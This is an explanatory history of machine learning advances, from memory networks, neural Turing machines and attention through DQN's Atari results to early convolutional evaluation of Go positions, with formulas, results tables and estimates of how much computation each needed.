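An LSTM cell can carry a number across a thousand steps, but a recurrent network still has to fit all its input so far into a state of fixed size. Sutskever's translation system represented every sentence with 8,000 numbers, whether it had five words or fifty. Every unit in the state feeds every other, so doubling the state's size quadruples the recurrent weights and the arithmetic at each step.

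In September and October 2014, three papers proposed similar networks. Each network keeps a list of vectors outside its state and learns to look up the relevant ones, so the list can grow without adding weights. Two of the designs, the memory network and the neural Turing machine, were meant to give neural networks a general-purpose memory. The third applied the lookup to the words of a sentence during translation. This method became known as attention and was by far the most influential of the three.

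The idea of a separate memory was decades old by 2014. W. K. Taylor worked around 1960 on machines that stored input vectors and retrieved the nearest match, as Karl Steinbuch and Uwe Piske did later. In 1992 Sreerupa Das, Lee Giles and Guo-Zheng Sun built a neural pushdown automaton, a recurrent network with a stack that it could learn to use by gradient descent. The same year, Schmidhuber published a design in which one network rapidly changes the weights of another, and these "fast weights" serve as a memory. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in 1995 that a recurrent network with suitable weights can carry out any computation, so an external memory is not necessary in principle. Their proof did not show how to find such weights by training.

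### Memory networks

*Memory Networks* (Weston, Chopra and Bordes, 2014) describes a question-answering system built at Facebook. One part converts text to vectors, a second writes to memory, a third searches the memory and a fourth produces the answer. In the version tested, the second part simply put each sentence in the next empty slot and left it unchanged.

Suppose that, in a story, Joe picked up some milk, travelled to the office, left the milk and went to the bathroom, and the question is where the milk is now. The program scores every stored sentence against the question and picks the best match, which should be the one about Joe leaving the milk. It then scores the sentences again, against both the question and the first match, and should pick the one about Joe travelling to the office. Finally, it ranks every word in its vocabulary and answers "office". Training sets the weights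 used to compute these scores.

Picking the single best match causes a problem for backpropagation, because a small change in the weights usually leaves the choice and the error the same, so the derivative is zero. Weston and his co-authors avoided this by labelling the sentences needed to answer each training question, and they trained the program to choose them.

"Memory Networks" tested its model on stories from a simulated world of four characters, three objects and five rooms. On the hardest version, the memory network answered 99.9% of questions correctly, compared with 29.0% for an LSTM and 17.8% for an ordinary recurrent network. A memory network limited to one lookup scored 44.4%, so the high score depended on the second lookup. The comparison with the LSTM is less fair, because the LSTM learned from answers alone, while the memory network was also shown which sentences supported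 them.

The group also stored 14 million facts taken from the web and used them to rank candidate answers to real questions. The memory network scored 0.72 out of 1, about the same as an earlier method at 0.73, and adding a simple count of matching words raised its score to 0.82. With only one lookup per question, the system closely resembled the earlier method, so this test is poor evidence for the new design. Sorting the facts into clusters and searching only the relevant ones made lookup about 80 times faster and lowered the score only slightly, from 0.82 to 0.80.

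### Learning without labelled sentences

Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015), in *End-To-End Memory Networks*, removed the need for labels by replacing the single choice with a weighted average. Let u be a vector for the question, and let each stored sentence i have two vectors, m_i for matching and c_i for its content. The network computes

p_i = exp(u · m_i) / Σ_j exp(u · m_j)

o = Σ_i p_i c_i

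where u · m_i multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the products. The first formula, called a softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Every stored sentence contributes a little to o, so a small change in any score changes the answer slightly, and backpropagation can work from the answers alone. The network then adds o to u and repeats the lookup. Sukhbaatar and colleagues called each repetition a hop.

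Their main test was bAbI, 20 sets of questions that Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015), in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, generated from a simulation with a vocabulary of about 150 words. Each set tests one skill, such as counting, simple deduction, or combining three facts. A system passes a set if it answers at least 95% of the questions correctly, a threshold that Weston and his co-authors admitted was arbitrary.

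| System | Labelled sentences | Mean error, 1,000 training questions per set | Sets failed | Mean error, 10,000 training questions per set | Sets failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | no | 51.3% | 20 | 36.4% | 16 |
| End-to-end memory network, best version | no | 12.4% | 11 | 4.2% | 3 |
| Memory network, improved version | yes | 6.7% | 4 | 3.2% | 2 |

The end-to-end network and the LSTM learned from the same information, so this comparison is fairer than the one in 2014. Adding lookups also reduced the mean error in one version of the network trained on 1,000 questions per set, from 25.8% with one lookup to 15.6% with two and 13.3% with three.

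One result also shows that explanations of a model's failure can be wrong. Weston and his co-authors found that their system could not learn to find paths between rooms even from 10,000 examples, and they thought the task required a general search procedure. When Sukhbaatar's group made the network larger and put rectified units after each hop, the error on path finding fell from 66.5% to 2.3% without a search procedure.

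However, the same network sometimes failed badly and sometimes did well, depending on its random starting weights, so the group trained it ten times and kept the run with the lowest training error. Leaving out the softmax at the beginning of training also helped, reducing the error from 52.1% to 1.6% on a test of simple induction with 1,000 training questions.

The group also tested the memory network on predicting the next word of ordinary text. On a standard collection of newspaper articles, it scored 111 and a small, tuned LSTM scored 115, where lower is better. Very large LSTMs with dropout still held the record.

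### How a neural Turing machine works

Memory networks could read selectively, but they stored everything in order and never revised it. *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014), a paper from DeepMind, presented a network that also learns what to write, where to write it and what to erase. The name refers to Alan Turing's theoretical machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape.

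A neural Turing machine's memory is a table, which had 128 rows of 20 numbers in the experiments. At each step, a neural network called the controller receives an input and what it read from memory at the previous step. The controller can be an LSTM or a feedforward network, which has no internal state. Besides its ordinary output, it produces instructions for one or more read and write heads. Each head assigns every row a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to 1, rather than selecting a single row.

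The first way to set these weights is by content. The controller produces a key, a vector resembling what it wants to find, and the program measures the similarity s_i between the key and each row. (It uses the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.) The weight of row i is

w_i = exp(β × s_i) / Σ_j exp(β × s_j)

where β is a sharpness that the controller also chooses. Take three rows with similarities of 1, 0.5 and 0.

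| Sharpness β | Weight of row 1 | Weight of row 2 | Weight of row 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |

At sharpness 1, the head reads a blurred mixture of all three rows. At sharpness 10, it reads almost exactly row 1. But backpropagation corrects a row's score in proportion to the row's weight, so at sharpness 10 the network learns almost nothing from row 3. If row 3 was the right one, the network may never learn to read it. This probably helps explain why results depended so much on the network's starting weights, and why leaving out the softmax at first helped Sukhbaatar's group.

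The second way is by location, which lets a head step through the table regardless of what the rows contain. A gate between 0 and 1 first blends the content weights with the previous step's weights. If the gate is 0, the head starts from its previous position. The controller then shifts the weights along the table, typically by one row forwards or backwards.

Shifting can also blur the weights. If a head puts 0.8 of its weight on the intended shift and 0.1 on each neighbouring one, only about 29% of the weight is on the right row after ten shifts. A final step therefore raises each weight to a power of at least 1 and rescales the results to add up to 1. With a power of 2, weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 become 0.015, 0.97 and 0.015.

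Once the weights are set, reading gives the weighted average of the rows:

r = Σ_i w_i M_i

Writing has two parts, modelled on the gates of an LSTM. The controller produces an erase vector e, with values between 0 and 1, and an add vector a. For each row,

new M_i = M_i × (1 − w_i e) + w_i a

where the multiplications work number by number. A row with weight 0 stays exactly as it was, and a row with weight 1 and e equal to 1 has its old content replaced by a. Every operation is smooth, so backpropagation can train the controller from examples of inputs and correct outputs, without being told how to use the table.

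### Copying, recalling and sorting

Graves and colleagues compared the neural Turing machine with three-layer LSTMs on five artificial tasks. The table gives the number of weights for the version with a feedforward controller.

| Task | Weights, neural Turing machine | Weights, LSTM | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a sequence | 17,162 | 1,352,969 | Both learn lengths up to 20, but only the machine extends to much longer ones |
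| Copy it several times | 16,712 | 5,312,007 | Both learn; the machine handles longer sequences but loses count after about ten copies |
| Given one item of a list, recall the next | 146,845 | 1,344,518 | The machine learns much faster and extends to longer lists |
| Predict bits from changing statistics | 14,656 | 331,905 | Small advantage for the machine |
| Sort by priority | 508,305 | 384,424 | The machine has a much lower error |

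In training for the copying task, the networks saw up to 20 random vectors of eight bits each, followed by an end marker, and had to repeat them. The trained neural Turing machine could copy sequences of 120 vectors with few mistakes, although it duplicated one vector, which shifted all the later ones out of place. The LSTM failed on sequences slightly longer than 20. The neural Turing machine did better because it wrote each vector to the next row of its table, returned to the first row at the end marker and read the rows in order, much as a programmer would. This procedure works for any sequence that fits in the table.

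In the sorting task, the networks received 20 vectors with priorities and had to return the 16 with the highest priority, in order. The machine used each vector's priority to determine where in the table to write it, then read the table from one end to the other. The feedforward version needed eight heads to do this well.

The LSTM scores may not be the best possible. Graves and colleagues were surprised that the LSTM did better at repeated copying than at simple copying, and suggested that this was because the repeated copying task used a larger LSTM and shorter sequences. A larger LSTM might have learned the simple task better too. But more weights would probably not have given it a copying procedure that works at any length, since the larger LSTM also failed on longer sequences.

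### The differentiable neural computer

In October 2016 the same DeepMind group published an improved machine, the differentiable neural computer, in *Nature*. It tracks which rows are free and the order in which it wrote to them, so it can find related items even when they aren't next to each other in the table.

IEEE Spectrum described tests in which the differentiable neural computer had to answer questions about networks of connections, such as finding the shortest route between two London Underground stations. Training consisted of increasingly difficult lessons. The machine completed them all, with 98.8% accuracy on the last. A neural network without external memory failed the first lesson, with 37% accuracy after almost two million examples. That network also failed the first lesson on block puzzles, which the differentiable neural computer solved by writing its planned moves to memory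 before carrying them out.

These results went well beyond copying and sorting, but the problems were still small and artificial. Jay McClelland, a cognitive scientist at Stanford who reviewed the paper, compared the memory to the papyrus on which Euclid wrote, which was useful for recording insights but was not their source. Herbert Jaeger of Jacobs University Bremen called the system "just one among dozens" of new learning designs.

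### Attention in translation

Translation put the same kind of lookup to practical use. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that the fixed-size state was why early neural translators did badly on long sentences. Their network reads the English sentence in both directions and keeps a vector h_j for every word, instead of only the final state. Before producing each French word i, a small network scores how well every h_j fits the current state of the translation. A softmax turns the scores into weights α_ij, and the translator receives

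c_i = Σ_j α_ij h_j

Attention is the read operation of a neural Turing machine, except that the memory rows are the words of the input sentence and a learned score replaces cosine similarity. It has no write operation because the program creates new rows for each sentence and then discards them.

The weights show which English words the network uses at each point. French reverses the order of "European Economic Area", to *zone économique européenne*, so the largest weight jumps ahead to "Area" for *zone* and then moves back one word at a time. In 2013 Graves had published a similar mechanism for generating handwriting, but its focus could only move forwards, which would not work for translation.

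Bahdanau and colleagues trained networks with and without attention on the same sentences. For each maximum sentence length, they used the same model of GPU to train both networks.

| Network | Longest training sentence | GPU hours | Passes through the data | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-size state | 30 words | 109 | 6.4 | 13.93 |
| Attention | 30 words | 113 | 3.6 | 21.50 |
| Fixed-size state | 50 words | 108 | 4.5 | 17.82 |
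| Attention | 50 words | 111 | 2.2 | 26.75 |
| Attention, trained longer | 50 words | 252 | 5.0 | 28.45 |

Among networks trained on sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the score by 8.9 points with almost the same training time. Each update took about twice as long, so the attention network was trained on only half as much data. Training it for more than twice as long added just 1.7 points. The attention network also processed the sentence backwards and therefore had more weights, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of attention. But its score held steady even for sentences of 50 words or more, while the other network's score dropped steeply with length, as expected if its fixed-size state was the problem.

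One example sentence says that a doctor's right to admit patients is based on his status as a health care worker at a hospital. The network without attention translated the beginning correctly, but then based the right on the doctor's "state of health". The network with attention translated the whole sentence correctly.

The conventional phrase-based system still scored higher overall, at 33.3. Much of the gap came from rare words, because the neural networks' vocabularies held only the 30,000 most common words in each language. On sentences containing only those words, the attention network that trained for longer scored 36.15 and the phrase-based system 35.63. The phrase-based system was also trained on an extra 418 million words of text.

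### From attention to the Transformer

According to *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), Thang Luong's group later replaced the small scoring network with a direct product of the two vectors, which takes less computation. In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced the Transformer, which dropped the recurrent network.

In a Transformer, the network computes three vectors for each position in a text: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of each position's query with the keys of all the positions, divides each product by the square root of the number of components in the vectors, and applies a softmax to get the weights for averaging the values. Without the division, vectors with many components would give large products, and the softmax would put nearly all the weight on one position, as in the example with sharpness 10, leaving almost no gradient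 for the rest.

The computation at each position doesn't depend on the results at earlier positions in the same layer, so a GPU can process the whole text at once during training. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, from 2,500 for 50 words to a million for 1,000 words.

In 2021 Imanol Schlag, Kazuki Irie and Schmidhuber showed that the Transformer's attention, without the softmax, is mathematically equivalent to a version of the fast weights of the early 1990s. But the softmax matters in practice, because it lets a network single out one item among many.

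### Why explicit memories did not spread

At the end of 2015, explicit memories looked at least as promising as attention. Mallah (2015) counted combinations of deep learning and new memory designs among the year's most important work in *The Top A.I. Breakthroughs of 2015*, a review for the Future of Life Institute. Competing designs multiplied, though few found practical uses. *Learning Efficient Algorithms with Hierarchical Attentive Memory* (2016) lists networks with a stack, networks that move pointers through a memory by trial and error, and one that imitates the parts of an ordinary computer.

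One obstacle was that neural Turing machines were hard to train. Mark Collier and Joeran Beel reported in 2018 that several public implementations were unstable or did not reproduce the published results. They found that the initial contents of the memory table made a large difference, which the original paper gives little attention.

Another obstacle was the time and memory needed to access every row. In *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes*, Rae, Hunt and colleagues (2016) found that a neural Turing machine with a million rows took 12 seconds for a single step of training, forwards and backwards. It also had to keep a copy of the whole table for each step of a sequence, because backpropagation needs the earlier contents. For 100 steps, this required about 30 megabytes with 64 rows and 29 gigabytes with 64,000.

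Rae's group, also at DeepMind, fixed most of this with a better algorithm. Their network's heads read only the four or eight rows most similar to the key, which an index finds without searching the whole table. They write only to rows they have just read or to the row that has gone unused for longest. The program records these few changes instead of copying the table, and undoes them during the backward pass. Running time fell from 12 seconds to 7 milliseconds, and memory use from 29 gigabytes to 8 megabytes.

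Sparse memory access did not hurt learning. After training on recall tasks with sequences of up to 10,000 steps, the sparse machine could handle sequences of 200,000. A sparse version of the differentiable neural computer passed 19 of the 20 bAbI sets, the best result its developers knew of. Yet the sparse machines were not widely adopted either, so computing requirements can't be the whole explanation. The machines still had to process a sequence one step at a time, because each read could depend on the write before it, and looking up scattered rows makes poor use of a GPU.

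Attention avoided most of these difficulties. It had nothing to erase or allocate. Bahdanau and colleagues acknowledged that scoring every input word for every output word could become a problem in other tasks, but their sentences typically had only 15 to 40 words. By a rough count, this scoring made up less than a tenth of the network's arithmetic. Attention also improved machine translation, which companies already wanted, while there was no demand for neural networks that could sort 20 vectors.

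### Learned memory since 2024

Transformers need a lot of computation to apply attention to very long texts, and they keep no record of a text after processing it. Several recent designs address these memory problems by reusing parts of the earlier work.

Titans, which Ali Behrouz, Peilin Zhong and Vahab Mirrokni of Google introduced at the start of 2025, can write to memory while it reads. Its memory is a small neural network inside the larger one. For each new piece of text, Titans adjusts the small network's weights by gradient descent, making larger changes for content that the memory predicted badly. A forgetting factor gradually removes old content. This combines fast weights with the selective writing and erasing of a neural Turing machine. Behrouz and colleagues tested it on texts of more than two million tokens (words or pieces of words), though only in models with fewer than a billion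 weights.

Other designs have a large table that stays fixed after training, more like the stored facts of a memory network. In December 2024 researchers at Meta reported on language models with up to 128 billion weights in such tables. The models look up only a few rows at a time, and they beat ordinary models that used more than twice as much compute. DeepSeek's Engram, from January 2026, calculates which rows to fetch directly from the last few tokens instead of comparing a query with keys, so the computation needed for a lookup does not depend on the size of the table. Because the addresses can be calculated in advance, the table can sit in a computer's ordinary memory instead of the scarcer memory of its GPUs. DeepSeek reported that a model with 27 billion weights did better with Engram than without it at the same size and compute.

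*How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) returns to the original tasks with small memory machines that keep track of position using a set of repeating cycles. In one experiment the cycles had lengths of 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, so their combination repeats only after 15,015 steps. After training on at most 40 symbols, all three machines for reversing a sequence and two of three for duplicating one made no mistakes on any test input up to 15,015 symbols, about 375 times the maximum training length. The neural Turing machine of 2014 had managed about six times its training length before its table was full.

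### Could this have been done in the 1990s?

Researchers could have trained the models with explicit memories on old machines. In the recall task, the neural Turing machine made almost no errors after about 30,000 training sequences. That training took roughly a trillion operations, which would have taken about three hours on a 1997 machine. One training run of an end-to-end memory network on a bAbI set would have taken a few minutes. Finding these designs would have taken many more runs, but the runs were short enough for a researcher to do them.

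Giving the older method more compute did not achieve the same result. In the recall task, the LSTM had nine times as many weights and still made errors after a million sequences, having used more than 200 times as much arithmetic. The graph tests of 2016 support the same conclusion. These memories were therefore an algorithmic advance that did not depend on later hardware, so something else must have caused the 22-year delay after the pushdown automaton and fast weights. This conclusion applies only to small artificial tasks, because nobody showed in this period that explicit memories beat the best alternatives on a large practical problem.

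Attention was also an algorithmic advance, but its benefit for translation would have been very hard to discover on the computers of the 1990s. Training the translation network with attention took 111 hours and roughly 150 million billion operations, about a third of AlexNet's total. The same training would have taken almost 50 years on a 1997 machine. But faster hardware does not explain the gain over the older design, because both networks trained for nearly the same time on the same type of GPU. There was also no delay between method and result, as Bahdanau and colleagues published both in the same paper.

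## Learning Atari games from pixels, 2013 to 2015

Networks that read digits or translate sentences train on examples with known answers, but a program learning a video game must learn without them. It receives the screen image, chooses joystick moves and sometimes scores points, perhaps long after the move that earned them. In December 2013 DeepMind, then a small London company, reported that a single network design could learn seven Atari games this way. A larger version followed in *Nature* in February 2015, with results for 49 games.

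### Q-learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards by trying actions to find the way of acting that earns the most reward in total. Later rewards usually count for less, with each step of delay multiplying a reward's value by a factor γ, slightly below 1.

Q(s, a) is an estimate of the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s and playing as well as possible from then on. Any such estimate of future reward is called a value function. With accurate values of Q, playing well only requires choosing the action with the highest one. In 1989 Christopher Watkins published a rule for learning them. When action a leads from situation s to situation s′ and earns reward r, the program changes its estimate:

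Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α is a step size, and the maximum is over all actions a′ available in the new situation.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Suppose the estimate for moving left is 2, the move earns 1 point, and the best action on the next screen has an estimate of 3. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. That is 1.7 above the old estimate, so the new estimate is 2 + 0.1 × 1.7 = 2.17. Over many games, these updates pass the value of a point back, step by step, to the moves that led to it.

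Watkins's program could store a separate number for each pair of situation and action. Atari games have far too many possible screens for that, so DeepMind used a neural network to estimate Q and trained it to reduce the squared difference between its output and the target.

### Old parts

Nearly every part of DeepMind's system, the deep Q-network or DQN, was already available.

| Part | Origin | What it does |
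|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Watkins, 1989 | Supplies the learning rule |
| Convolutional network trained by backpropagation | LeCun's group, 1989 | Finds patterns anywhere on the screen |
| Experience replay | Long-Ji Lin, 1992 | Stores past play and trains on it again |
| Neural value function | Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, 1992 | Estimates future reward with a network |
| Neural fitted Q-iteration | Martin Riedmiller, 2005 | Refits a Q-network to all stored experience |
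| Arcade Learning Environment | Marc Bellemare and colleagues, 2012 | Gives programs access to Atari games |

TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, was the most encouraging precedent. According to Parr's *DQN and Atari Games* (2025), it learned from raw board positions to play as well as an earlier network trained on expert moves. After Tesauro added hand-chosen features and let it play a million games against itself, it played about as well as the best humans.

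For about twenty years, attempts to repeat the backgammon success in other domains often failed. The programs learned bad strategies, or their weights grew without limit. Some researchers suspected that backgammon was a special case because the dice force a program to explore many positions. Most researchers went back to linear value functions, which are weighted sums of hand-designed features.

Riedmiller's method was more stable, but each round of training took time proportional to the amount of experience collected so far. He later joined DeepMind and co-wrote the 2013 paper.

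### What DeepMind built

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, described a network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer of 256 rectified units. Its input was the last four frames in shades of grey, shrunk and cropped to 84 × 84 pixels, so it could detect movement. It had one output for each joystick action, which meant that a single run of the network gave all the Q-values for a screen. The program chose an action every fourth frame and repeated it in between. (In Space Invaders it chose every third frame, because the lasers blink and were invisible at intervals of four.)

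Consecutive frames look almost the same, and training a network on them in order can reinforce its mistakes. If its best action is currently to move left, for example, most new training examples come from the left of the screen. DQN therefore used Lin's experience replay, storing the last million frames and training on random batches of 32.

The 2015 version added a third convolutional layer and a target network. In ordinary Q-learning, changing the weights also changes the target that the network is trained to match. To keep the targets more stable, DeepMind computed them with the target network, a separate copy of the main network that was updated only occasionally.

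The 2013 scores below are averages, and the human's is the median after about two hours of practice at each game.

| Game | Random play | Best earlier linear learner | DQN | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
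| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

DQN beat the human player on three games but scored far below human level on Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Mnih and colleagues attributed this gap to the need for longer-term strategy in those games. The settings were largely the same for every game, but each game needed its own training run from scratch.

In 2015 DQN reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score in 29 of 49 games. It trained on 200 million frames of each game, or about 39 days of continuous play.

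### Removing the parts

The *Nature* paper included ablations on five games, with each version trained for a fifth as long as in the main experiment. Brunskill (2022) lists the scores side by side in *Lecture 6* of a Stanford course.

| Game | Linear | Deep network, neither addition | Target network only | Replay only | Both (DQN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 62 | 29 | 141 | 831 | 1,006 |
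| River Raid | 2,345 | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,102 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 656 | 275 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 301 | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

Replay helped more than the target network in four games but less in Seaquest. Neither adds much arithmetic, although replay needs a lot of memory. Without them, the deep network played Breakout barely better than random, so a convolutional network and plain Q-learning were clearly not enough here.

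The full DQN scored from three to about a hundred times as much as a linear version that also had replay and a target network. Brunskill observes that a deep network without them sometimes did worse than the linear version, but that comparison is unfair because only the linear version had these additions. The linear version also worked directly on pixels, and no weighted sum of individual pixels can express "the ball is just left of the paddle" for every position of the paddle. The experiment therefore shows that the learner needed good features, but not that a deep network had to find them.

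### A linear learner with better features

In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015) tested whether hand-designed features would be enough. They used Sarsa(λ), a 1994 algorithm closely related to Q-learning, with a linear value function. Then they copied three properties of DeepMind's network into the features, one at a time.

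The first set of features recorded the relative positions of colours. Each feature indicated whether a particular arrangement, such as a yellow pixel three tiles below a red one, appeared anywhere on the screen. Earlier features had tied such pairs to fixed places. With the same 5,000 games of training, this change raised the average Pong score from −19.2, a heavy loss, to 4.9, a win. The second set compared the current screen with the one five frames earlier, which captured movement. The third grouped neighbouring pixels of one colour into blobs, a crude kind of object detection. The next table gives average scores after 200 million frames.

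| Features | Pong | Breakout | Q*bert | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative position | 10.9 | 7.1 | 3,648 | 505 |
| Also movement | 18.9 | 15.0 | 3,609 | 583 |
| Also blobs | 20.1 | 46.7 | 6,947 | 723 |

Liang and colleagues trained the final version 24 times on each game. The median-scoring run beat DQN's published score in 21 of 49 games, and the best run did so in 32. The median-scoring run achieved more than 75% of the human score in 20 games and the best run in 34, compared with 29 for DQN.

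Taking the best of 24 runs makes the linear learner look better than it typically was. But DeepMind had trained DQN only once per game, tested it every 4 million frames and reported the best of those tests, which hides any later collapse. During training, DQN also received a signal when it lost a life, which the linear learner had to infer from the score. Liang and colleagues judged their method competitive but probably slightly worse overall, which seems fair. They also note that the older linear learners in DeepMind's comparison had trained on far less play, so some of DQN's apparent lead came from having more training data.

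Both systems could also score well by memorising a sequence of moves, because Atari games are deterministic. DeepMind began each game with a random number of idle steps to discourage this. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), Machado, Bellemare and colleagues preferred "sticky actions", a stronger remedy that adds randomness throughout the game.

So a deep network was not necessary to play at roughly DQN's level, though I would not say it contributed little. The linear features came two years after DQN, were modelled on its structure, and relied on the flat, distinctly coloured shapes of early video games. DQN worked from greyscale images and needed no hand-designed description of objects. The network improved generality more than scores, at least in 2015.

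### Could DeepMind have done it in 2005?

Mnih and colleagues wondered what "two decades of hardware improvements" since TD-Gammon might make possible, together with newer networks and algorithms. Their own experiment needed surprisingly little of that improvement. OpenAI counts 2.3 million billion operations for one 2013 training run, about a two-hundredth of AlexNet's total. (The count assumes three input frames instead of four, so the true figure is slightly higher.)

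At the reported pace of 50,000 updates every half hour, the 5 million updates in that count took about 50 hours. That is 13 billion useful operations per second, less than 1% of the peak speed of one of AlexNet's GPUs. The batches and the network were too small to keep most of such a chip busy.

If speeds grew tenfold every four years, a machine from 2005 would do about 10 billion operations per second and finish training on one game in under three days. This estimate is probably too optimistic. When Liang's group ran the 2015 version of DQN on a desktop processor released in 2014, it processed only 20 frames per second, or roughly two or three billion useful operations per second. At that speed the 2013 run would take around ten days, and on a 2005 processor it might have taken a month or more. A laboratory with seven computers, one for each game, could still have done it.

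Memory would have been a bigger problem in 2005. A million frames of 84 × 84 pixels take up 7 gigabytes at one byte per pixel, and an ordinary PC then had about one gigabyte or less. A team would have needed a server, a smaller store of experience or frequent reading from disk.

The 49-game experiment used 200 million frames per game. At 20 frames per second, that would take 116 days per game, or more than 15 years for all 49 on one processor. A GPU version ran at about 330 frames per second, which cut the time to a week per game. The linear learner ran at 280 to 1,500 frames per second without a GPU, so even its slowest game took little more than a week.

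### Better scores from less play, and from more computers

The first large improvement on DQN came from new methods. *Rainbow* (2017) combined six additions to DQN, such as replaying surprising experiences more often, which raised final scores and reduced the amount of play needed. Its median score was 223%, on a scale where random play is 0% and the human tester's score is 100% (Brundage, *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, 2018). Ape-X, published soon afterwards, reached 434% by running many copies of the game on many machines. Bellemare told Brundage that comparisons between such results and earlier ones partly reflected how much computing power researchers could get. He thought that no system had passed 300% by the end of 2017 with compute held equal.

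*Learning to Play* (2026) credits DeepMind's Agent57 with success in 57 games in 2020. Agent57 needed nearly 80 billion frames of play. In 2022, another DeepMind group reached the same standard with 390 million, about 200 times fewer. EfficientZero, from 2021, came close to DQN's 2015 performance with a five-hundredth of the play, about two hours per game. It learned to predict the game and searched ahead, which takes much more arithmetic for each frame, so better methods can reduce the play needed without reducing the computation.

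In *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024), Clark, Towers and colleagues aimed to reduce training time on a single desktop computer. Their agent trains on 200 million frames in under 12 hours, compared with 35 hours for Rainbow, and equals or beats the human score in 52 of 60 games. The average of the middle half of its scores is 7.4 times the human level, compared with 1.9 times for Rainbow.

Part of the saving comes from fitting the method to the hardware. The agent plays 64 games at once and makes one update on 256 examples every 64 steps, whereas Rainbow made one on 32 examples every four steps. It therefore trains on half as many examples per step as Rainbow, in batches large enough to keep a GPU busy.

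The most valuable of the six components Clark and colleagues added was a larger convolutional network with residual connections. On a five-game test, Rainbow with this network scored 6.3 and the complete agent scored 7.7. The deep network mattered more once there were good training methods and enough computing power to use a bigger one. The 2015 comparison with linear features used a small network, so it doesn't show this clearly.

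### An algorithmic advance with a late test environment

The first Atari result came 24 years after Q-learning but only about a year and a half after the Atari test environment. In the ablations, a deep network without replay and a target network failed at Breakout, so fast hardware did not make the older method work. The 2013 method would have run on 2005 hardware, though slowly.

DQN was therefore mainly an algorithmic advance, although an unusual one because it combined old methods. Only the target network was really new, and even that resembles Riedmiller's practice of fixing the targets before refitting. Compute mattered more for the breadth of the 2015 result and for how quickly DeepMind could try combinations until one worked. A researcher in 2005 would have needed weeks to test a single change, and more than a decade of failures suggested that it would not help.

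## Convolutional networks for judging Go positions, 1994 to 2017

Unlike Atari games such as Breakout, which award points every few seconds, a game of Go gives only a win or a loss after 200 moves or more, so a program has to judge who is ahead long before the end. No program did this well until 2015, when DeepMind's AlphaGo used one convolutional network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. DeepMind also tested how well AlphaGo played without some of its parts and on different numbers of processors, which provides unusually good evidence of how much those parts and the computing power contributed.

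### Why chess methods failed

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a 19 × 19 grid. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it, and wins by controlling more of the board than the opponent.

A chess program considers each legal move, each reply and so on, down to some depth. It scores the positions at the end with a formula and works backwards, assuming that both players choose their best moves. A typical position has about 35 legal moves in chess and 250 in Go, according to *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016). Looking four moves ahead therefore leads to about 1.5 million positions in chess and 3.9 billion in Go.

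Finding a good formula for judging positions was an even bigger problem. Counting pieces gives a good first estimate of who is winning at chess, but counting stones is little help in Go. A stone can also affect a fight that starts hundreds of moves later. According to *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly and colleagues, 2012), the best known formulas judged positions about as well as a beginner.

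Researchers compare Go programs using Elo ratings, which put players of very different strengths on one scale. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the stronger player should win this share of their games:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A player rated 230 points above an opponent has about a 79% chance of winning, since 1/(1 + 10^(−230/400)) ≈ 0.79. On KGS, a Go server, 230 points is roughly one amateur rank. Amateur ranks count down through the kyu grades to 1 kyu, then up from 1 dan.

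### Learning to judge positions in 1994

Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski (1994), in *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go*, tried to train a network to evaluate positions from experience. They first copied the approach of TD-Gammon, the backgammon program, on a small 9 × 9 board. A fully connected network with 40 hidden units played against itself and learned to predict the final margin. It needed 659,000 games to narrowly surpass Wally, a weak free program.

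They then made the network convolutional, because a pattern of stones usually means the same thing wherever it appears. They also trained it to predict who would own each point at the end of the game, so it could learn from 81 results per game instead of one. The new network had fewer than 500 weights and narrowly outperformed Wally after 3,000 games.

That is 220 times fewer games, but compute fell by less. The program used each shared weight at up to 81 points on the board, so judging a position may have taken up to 12 times as much arithmetic. Even then, total compute fell by a factor of at least about 18, on the same generation of hardware.

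A similar network learned to beat The Many Faces of Go, a commercial program, at a low playing level. It trained against Wally for 2,000 games and then against Many Faces for 1,000. The switch was necessary because the network had begun to overfit to Wally and was getting worse against other opponents.

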